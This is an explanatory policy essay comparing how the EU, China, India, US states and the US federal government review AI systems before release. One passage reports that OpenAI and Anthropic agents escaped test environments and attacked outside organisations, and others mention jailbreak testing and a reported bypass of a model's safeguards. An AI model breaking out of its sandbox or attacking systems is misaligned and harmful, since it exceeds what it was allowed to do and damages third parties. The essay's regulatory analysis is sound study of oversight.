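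In practice the fine was far from certain. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives the main figures from the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department received two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, operators directed only three correctly. The city found one problem in the published documents of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

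That comparison is some of the best evidence for competent outside review, because both teams looked at the same companies. It shows that reviewers can find many more defects in the documents, but not that anybody then fixed the hiring tools. The Comptroller's office reported, in a summary reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Reviewing documents more carefully can't solve that problem. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more reviews on its own initiative, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warned companies that enforcement may become stricter.

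Researchers have also suggested changes to the law. Wright and colleagues would apply it to any tool that gives applicants a score or rank, whatever weight the employer claims to give the result. This would remove much of the doubt about whether the law required a missing audit. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the regulator for a permanent public collection, and want auditors to have more access to the tools. The regulator could then at least see who had stopped filing, but it would also need people to read the files. Many of the European officials FRA interviewed said that individual complaints already took up the time they needed for investigations of their own.

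Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI could have provided a broader test than New York's, because it would have covered far more kinds of decision. Most companies using such systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters would have had to assess them every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. They would have had to keep the assessments for at least three years and give copies to the state's attorney general on request, but the public would not have seen the full documents.

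Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed it from February to June 2026, then repealed the assessment duties in May 2026 with Senate Bill 189, before any company had to comply. Some companies had presumably begun to prepare, but there is no record of compliance to study. The repeal shows that the duties lacked lasting political support, but not whether they would have made any system safer or fairer.

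## What must AI providers show European authorities before release?

The European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI but kept them, unlike Colorado, which repealed its own. Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, the company that develops a high-risk system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market (the "provider") has to prepare a good deal of evidence, but it seldom has to wait for an official to review that evidence before release.

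### High-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or face recognition. It can also be high-risk because it keeps a product safe, if that product already needs outside certification, as many medical devices do. The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The legislators explain in the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

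The duties do not apply to a system already on the market by the new date unless its provider later changes the design significantly. Further copies of the same system are also exempt, so a provider with a nearly finished product has a reason to launch it in November 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

Suppose a software company builds the model that the insurer in the earlier example wants for setting health insurance premiums, a use the AI Act lists as high-risk. The Act, unlike the GDPR, puts the main burden on the software company. The company must test and document the model, manage its risks and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must then complete a conformity assessment, a check that the model meets the Act's requirements.

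Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Article 43, under which companies carry out this assessment themselves for nearly every listed use. The company signs a declaration that the model complies, attaches the CE mark used on European products, and enters the model in an EU database. It can then start selling, and no official has to read the documentation first. The company must keep the declaration for ten years and give a copy to any national authority that asks.

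Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied standards or specifications that the EU recognises. Otherwise they need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent testing organisation designated by a national authority. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, that certificate must come instead from the regulator that enforces the Act, the national market surveillance authority.

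Certificates for biometric systems last up to four years, and any substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This partly solves the problem of AI that changes every few months, if the provider can predict the changes.

In an emergency, a market surveillance authority may authorise a system before its assessment is complete. The police may use a system first and apply for authorisation afterwards, but if the authority refuses, they must stop using it and discard the results. When an authority grants permission in advance, the other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object, and are treated as agreeing if they do not.

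### Exemptions and filings

A provider can decide that a system listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act isn't high-risk. Article 6 allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. A tool that copies qualifications from CVs into a form might qualify, but one that scores the applicants would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

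New York employers make a similar judgement when they decide that a hiring tool doesn't "substantially assist" them, but they leave no record of it. A European provider must write down its reasoning and register the system before release, so the public can see who has claimed the exemption, except in policing, migration and border control, where entries are not public. Legislators kept this registration in 2026 but shortened the form. Providers must still state which condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds, so anyone who doubts the claim depends on a regulator to request the full reasoning. A provider that wrongly believes its product isn't on the list doesn't register it.

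Under Article 27, the insurer itself must assess the premium model's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover who is likely to be harmed, how staff will oversee the model and what the insurer will do if something goes wrong. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The insurer can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, and in similar cases it may rely on an assessment the software company has already made.

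The insurer must then send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. This is better than the GDPR's consultation procedure in one respect, because the insurer has to send the form even if it scores the risk of unfair premiums at 6 instead of 12. But Article 27 doesn't require the authority to reply or the insurer to wait, and it doesn't clearly state that the form must arrive before the insurer starts using the model.

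### Testing on real people

A small trial of a high-risk AI system can need more permission than a full launch. Under Article 60, a provider testing an unfinished high-risk system in real conditions must first submit a plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved. Where national law doesn't recognise tacit approval, the provider must wait for authorisation, according to the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal.

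Suppose the software company submits a plan on 1 March to test the premium model on 500 volunteers. If it has heard nothing by 31 March, it can start in any country that accepts silence as approval. It must normally get the volunteers' informed consent, be able to reverse the model's decisions, and finish within six months, or twelve with an extension. However, it needs no approval to sell the finished model to any health insurer in Europe.

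This makes some sense, because the volunteers encounter the model before it has passed its conformity assessment. But the company carries out that assessment itself, so later customers don't get the outside check that the volunteers had.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed S.B. 1047. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass the Act's threshold in about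 three days.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. These powers partly address the objection that training compute is a poor measure of danger.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The imagined developer planning a 1 March release would probably know that its model would meet the threshold when it booked the computing time. If it settled its plans on 1 September, the notification would be due by 15 September, more than five months before the release.

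A notification this early can't contain much, though. The developer has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it doesn't yet know how good the model will be at finding software flaws. The developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. Article 52 doesn't make the developer pause training or delay release in the meantime.

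Evidence about the models' dangers comes later. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against cyberattacks, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific commitments for companies that sign it.

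A signatory to the Code first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will generally decide which risks are acceptable and what to do as its models become more capable. The Code requires the signatory to finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and to give it to the AI Office within five working days of finishing it. The Office could therefore receive the framework only about a week before the release.

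In the Model Report, the company describes what the particular model can do and how it expects people to use it, records its tests and safeguards, and includes reports from any outside evaluators. It must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what changes would invalidate that judgement. Every signatory must examine the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The imagined developer should therefore report that testers get past its filter once in fifty attempts, and argue that this is acceptable.

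A developer can send the AI Office its Model Report as late as the day of release, for example on the morning of 1 March for a model released that afternoon. If it is acting in good faith, it may send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 working days later, around 22 March. The Code sets no review period, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the Office's opinion.

Signing is voluntary. The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Writer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the framework and the Model Report. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers weren't on the list.

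Companies that haven't signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, but they have to show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Signing has only a modest legal benefit, since EU legislators noted in 2026 that following a code doesn't create a presumption of compliance. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, so the Commission can't make the Model Report compulsory for Meta by approving the Code.

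### Notification, consultation or approval?

The table compares the main procedures. "Officials" includes the national authorities and the AI Office.

| Procedure | Trigger | What officials receive | Must the company wait? | If officials don't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessed conformity | Provider finds its system on the list | A database entry, and the rest on request | No | Sales go ahead |
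| Police face recognition without full use of standards | Intended use | Technical documentation | Yes, for a certificate | The provider can't sell |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Deployer's type and use | A completed form | No | Use goes ahead |
| Real-world testing | Provider plans a test | A testing plan | Yes, up to 30 days where silence counts | The test goes ahead, unless national law rules out tacit approval |
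| Article 52 notification | Mainly training compute | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | No | Training and release go ahead |
| Model Report | Planned release by a signatory | Test results, safeguards and reasons for release | No | Release goes ahead |

None of these is prior consultation in the GDPR's sense. The Act requires approval in a few cases, mostly for biometrics and trials. For frontier models, it requires early notification and a detailed report but no standstill period, so a model that can help criminals break into a hospital's computers may go on sale the same day the AI Office first sees the test results.

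The 2026 amendments made the Commission responsible for the assessment before release when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the Act requires an outside check. A frontier developer that turned its model into software for recognising emotions might have to apply to the Commission, which would pass the work to a notified body. The assessment covers the finished system and its particular use, but not the underlying model's ability to write a computer worm, for example.

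The early notification could still lead to informal consultation. Once the AI Office knows that a large training run is coming, it can ask the developer about it, much as Ireland's Data Protection Commission does with planned products. But the developer could say nothing more until release day without breaking the Code's timetable.

### The Commission's powers and the escaped agents

The Commission has much more power over a model once it is on the market. Since August 2026, if documents don't settle whether the provider complies, the Commission has been able to test the model through its programming interface or source code. It can then make the provider restrict or even withdraw the model.

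The AI Office has further powers over most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Its officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If the company won't cooperate, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Office must also publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, so other companies could learn more from these decisions than they do from Ireland's confidential discussions.

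The first test of these powers came quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October, says that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient, so it sent requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

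Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still deciding whether to investigate. That was faster than the Irish inquiry into PaLM 2, but too late to help Hugging Face. Asking for the Model Report a month earlier might not have helped, because the agents escaped during testing and the report is due only at release.

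### Does the Act cover testing before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

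Whether the exclusion applies may depend largely on which models the companies were testing. The exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so on its plain wording it would not cover tests of a model the company was already selling. The wording helps the companies much more if the model was unreleased.

The Commission can point to other parts of the Act that seem to apply before release. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission of models they may not have finished training. Both requirements would be hard to explain if the Act didn't cover anything before release. The companies could reply that Article 55 would still cover some development, because developers often retrain models they are already selling. They could also argue that having to notify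 the Commission about a model doesn't make its training subject to regulation.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Neither company seems to have planned such a trial, so the exclusion may still apply even if an agent breaks into another company's servers. That would be a strange result, because a company would be better protected if its agent got out by accident than if it had planned a real-world test.

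A compromise would treat the test itself as outside the Act, but let the Commission examine it once the company sells the model. The company would then have to show that it had assessed the model's risks properly, and an escape during testing would be important evidence. This seems to fit the wording of Articles 2 and 55 fairly well. Under Article 2(8), the company would still have to obey other EU law during the test. But the Commission could not use the AI Act's rules for models against a company that never put its model on the market, even if the model had broken into the same servers.

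## How have compulsory filing and permission worked in China and India?

In China, a company must satisfy the regulator before it releases a chatbot to the public, whereas a frontier developer in Europe may release its model on the same day it reports its test results. India announced a permission requirement in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later.

### Which services China's rules cover

China's basic rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly those that could shape what people think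 or help them to organise. A chatbot that answers questions about the news plainly qualifies, but a tool that removes strangers from holiday photographs might not.

Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank's staff can therefore use an unfiled model to help decide who gets a loan, although the decisions affect the public. The position on sales to businesses is less clear, because the Measures treat a company that supplies a model through a programming interface as a provider but apply only to services for the public. On that wording, a developer could probably sell the bank an unfiled model for internal use, but the bank couldn't put the same model in its customer app.

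The exemption also covers a developer's own internal deployment. If a Chinese company's agent broke out of a test environment, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did, the company might not yet have had to file the agent's underlying model.

### Filing and registration

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs two filing systems. The older one comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that have applied since March 2022. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, companies file their algorithms with the CAC's central office, and a generative AI service needs a second filing through the provincial office. A shopping app that only ranks products needs just the algorithm filing, but if the company adds a chatbot, the chatbot needs both filings.

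The provincial office receives the application for a generative AI service, but the company completes the filing with the national CAC. Apps that only call a model somebody else has already filed go through a lighter procedure, which the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), describes as local registration. For example, a start-up that builds a recipe assistant on DeepSeek's filed model registers with its local office, and the national CAC doesn't have to examine the model again. The app must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

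The Measures don't say outright that a company must file before it launches, and they give the CAC no deadline for answering. In practice, though, filing comes first. The Chinese news site ifeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) reports that companies must complete the filing before offering a language model to the public, and the number that a registered app receives is called a "launch number". The procedure therefore works much more like approval than the English word "filing" suggests.

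A company that breaks the Measures may receive a warning or an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend the service. The CAC can also ask other agencies to block a foreign service that doesn't comply.

### The security assessment

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (SAC/TC260) spelled out the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

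| What the company tests | Smallest question bank allowed | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions designed to expose the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
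| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company has to check the sampled answers using people, keywords and a classification model, and reach 90% with each. It must also update the main question bank at least once a month.

The final test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses anything political. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model must be able to discuss them. The main test checks that what the model writes is acceptable.

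A company can write the assessment questions and mark the answers itself, or hire an outside assessor. If it does the assessment itself, three responsible people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative and the head of the safety assessment. The report may state that the company meets the requirements only "partially", as long as it explains each failure.

The pass marks are averages across all the risks, so a model can do badly on one risk and still pass. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, or 2.5% of the total, and a model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 could still score about 97%. The bank of questions that a model should refuse needs only 20 out of 500 on that subject, so a model could answer all 20 and still refuse 96% of the bank.

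An average may be good enough for insulting or false content, where one bad answer usually does limited harm and the company can correct the model afterwards. It's a poor measure for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, because a single answer might be all they need. The imagined developer whose filter fails once in fifty attempts would comfortably pass a 95% refusal test, even if all 300 questions were about hacking.

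A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has supported the filing system since 1 November 2025. It keeps the 90% pass mark, a list of 31 risks, and a ban on any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud company helped draft it. Its American translators, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

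### Political content and severe risks

The assessment mainly tests for unacceptable content, especially political content. The 2024 document requires a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under "core socialist values" and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The eight risks include subversion, separatism and harm to the country's image, but also terrorism and pornography, which regulators in many other countries would want to screen for too.

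The same document told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to models that criminals could use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. These are much closer to the risks people worry about with frontier models. But the document set no questions, sample or pass mark for them, and its list of 31 risks doesn't name them. The 2025 standard leaves out the general chapter that contained the warning.

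Newer rules have mostly extended the system to other kinds of harm. Since 15 July 2026, China has had separate rules for AI companions, services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. They forbid companies to offer children a virtual partner or relative, or to encourage emotional dependence. Companies must send the provincial CAC a security assessment for any service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Zhang and Cai, 2026, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*). These thresholds are much easier to apply than "capacity for social mobilization", although a dangerous companion with 90,000 monthly users could fall below them.

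A more general change may come from the CAC's draft revision of its rules for internet services, published in July 2026, which has a new section on AI. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the section would strengthen the response to "larger" AI safety risks. These could eventually include cyberattacks or loss of control, but the summary also mentions labelling AI content, recommendation algorithms and the rights of platform workers. It does not mention a dangerous-capability test that a developer would have to pass before launch.

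### Counts, waiting times and refusals

The CAC regularly publishes how many services have completed the process. The table combines its latest notice with earlier figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

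| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed about 20 national filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Local registration is growing even faster. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 apps, compared with 133 completed national filings.

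These notices count only successful applications, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from them. They don't show how many applications the CAC refused, how many companies gave up, or how long the others waited. The number of public services that never filed is also unknown.

Apple's wait is the best known. *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Apple's AI features had still not reached mainland China, nearly two years after their launch elsewhere. Apple completed its filing for phones in July 2026 and announced no public release until December. It also had to add tablets and laptops to the filing, and had done so by 9 November.

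The CAC was not to blame for the whole delay. Reuters reported that Apple had trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support, which must have taken time, and the launch was still months away when the phone filing was complete. The filing date may also have depended on more than Apple's application. Sina's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) lists seven AI services that run on phones, including those of Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung, and all seven completed their filings in July. The CAC may have been deciding how to treat such services before it accepted any of their filings.

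### Is China's system a model for safety review?

Supporters of prior review can point out that China makes companies wait to launch AI services and still has a large AI industry. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot had both completed their filings by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). China also divides the work sensibly between national officials, who deal with the underlying model once, and local offices, which handle the many apps that companies build on it. Other countries could adopt this division of work without the list of forbidden subjects.

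The CAC can process 50 filings a month partly because the companies do the testing. A frontier regime would cover only a handful of developers but would need to examine each model much more deeply. The Chinese figures show that a regulator can handle many fairly standard files, but they are weak evidence that it could judge whether one unusually capable model was safe to release.

Regulators also seem to scrutinize models less after they pass. Under the 2024 document, companies are to repeat the assessment internally after an important update. Yet in September and October 2026 the CAC reported a change to the filing details of just one service, when more than 1,100 were on the list. Developers update their models often, so most updates probably don't go back to the national office.

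Secrecy makes it hard to tell how good the review is. The Measures require those who take part in assessments to protect companies' commercial secrets, and the public notices give no reasons for individual decisions. Officials may regularly find serious faults and make companies fix them, or they may mostly check that a chatbot doesn't embarrass the government. A published list of successful filings would look much the same either way. This secrecy, the vague trigger and the lack of a deadline also give officials a great deal of power to delay a service for political reasons without explanation.

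China's experience is fairly good evidence that compulsory review before launch is workable, but it's a poor guide to what the review should test. A government that wanted to screen for severe risks would need to set separate pass marks for the most dangerous abilities, use questions the developer hadn't written, and cover internal deployment.

### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, with national elections approaching, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to obtain its "explicit permission" before offering Indian users "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible, warn users with a pop-up and embed data in AI-generated content to help trace it. The Internet Governance Project (2024) links the decision to an answer Google's chatbot Gemini gave to a journalist's question about the prime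 minister.

The ministry imposed the requirement through an advisory, a notice to companies, without a new statute or formal rules. Swarajya reports that the advisory that soon replaced it relied on the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the IT Rules of 2021. Parliament did not write the Act to license AI models, so a company could have argued that it did not need permission. However, a large platform might not have wanted to test that argument against the ministry that regulates it.

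Critics of the advisory included start-up founders such as Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, who called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. The Indian Express reported that the government said the advisory was meant only for "large" platforms and not start-ups, but this didn't settle which models needed permission. The requirement could have covered every language model, since all are unreliable on some questions, or almost none if each company decided for itself whether its model was reliable.

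On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that removed the permission requirement. The law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* attributes the change to ambiguities in the first version, while another firm, Saraf and Partners, emphasises criticism that the ministry was trying to over-regulate AI. Companies could now offer an under-tested model if they labelled its output as possibly unreliable, but the new advisory covered a wider range of unlawful content than the first.

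Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. It was quick, but the ministry might have avoided it by asking companies what "under-tested" meant to them before publishing the first version. The rule also ended too soon to show how officials would have judged a model or how long they would have taken. Its replacement gave officials much less information, because it required a label warning users that a chatbot may be wrong but didn't require anyone to tell the ministry that the chatbot exists.

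## What happened when the US government reviewed frontier models without a statute?

After India dropped its permission rule, the United States moved towards one in 2026. By the end of June, Anthropic and OpenAI were offering their newest models only to customers the government had approved, even though no federal law required developers to consult anyone before releasing a frontier model and the president's order on the subject expressly ruled out licensing.

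### Voluntary testing and the order of 2 June

CAISI, the government's testing body, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. The new agreements allow tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), but they don't let CAISI delay a launch.

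According to Tech Policy Press, some officials wanted more and publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Others worried about American competitiveness. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

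President Trump signed the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It told several agencies to build a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether an unfinished model was covered and give the government access to it. The developer and officials would then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

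The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to its trusted partners, though people often describe this as 30 days before public release. If the imagined developer wanted those partners to start on 1 March, it would give the government access on 30 January at the earliest. The order doesn't set a date for the public release, so the developer couldn't use it to plan that release.

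The test also covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall outside the framework. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge the NSA's decision.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic intended it for a limited group of institutions doing cybersecurity work.

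Before launching Fable, Anthropic spent weeks testing its safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). These testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a method that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned at the launch that somebody probably would one day, and that every developer's safeguards have narrower weaknesses.

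At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

An online service can't easily tell its customers' nationalities, since a Canadian working in Ohio looks much like an American colleague. Anthropic therefore disabled both models worldwide, leaving its other models available. Some customers may not have known that they depended on Fable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to check for internal tools that called the models in the background, especially tools that switched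 to the latest model automatically.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The warnings came from Amazon and other companies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier model releases.

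This reply is good if the demonstration showed the most the method could do. In that case, shutting down Fable took almost nothing from criminals, who could use another model. But finding easy flaws doesn't prove the method would fail on harder ones. Anthropic itself had said in April that Mythos was too risky to distribute widely, so a way around the safeguards of a model in the same class deserved serious attention.

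Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the government published neither its evidence nor its reasoning. The government may also have had concerns besides the bypass. Semafor reported that officials worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

### How the government eased the limits

After two weeks of daily talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June to clear Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give access to its own foreign employees or those of these institutions. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on its releases. Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy him.

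The letter did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable, so the government had cleared Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. A listed bank's security team could search its own software with Mythos before a teacher could plan a lesson with Fable. Customers abroad didn't know when they would regain access, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington. On 27 June Anthropic was still negotiating, and a person familiar with the talks said the company expected to restore Fable soon.

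OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's letter but, at the administration's request, only as a preview for partners the government had approved. The public got the model 13 days later, on 9 July, after OpenAI had worked closely with the government, according to Forlini (2026). On 21 July, Google said it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the voluntary scheme had become an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the other side of American politics. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request. But the government's letter had just taken its main rival's best model off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to think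 that refusing would harm its business.

The table compares the order with what happened in June and July.

| Feature | Order of 2 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | NSA decision based on a classified threshold | Reported way round the safeguards | Government request |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days before partners get access | No deadline; partial clearance of Mythos after 14 days | No published deadline; public release 13 days after the preview |
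| Power to block | None | Licence requirement under export law | None used |
| If the government doesn't answer | The developer may release the model | The ban continues | Unclear |

### Was the export-control letter lawful?

The Commerce Department didn't publish its letter or name the legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Act lets the department send a company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction.

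The department uses such letters fairly often to control sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment. A manufacturer might learn, for example, that it needs a licence to supply one Chinese company. In the June letter, the department used the same kind of power against every foreign national, which Just Security calls unprecedented. The letter was also the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig.

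A separate article in Just Security points out that the June order invokes no statute, and argues that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme that lacked one. An "is informed" letter, sent under export law, at least rests on an Act of Congress, and the department can send one quickly because it doesn't have to write a public rule first.

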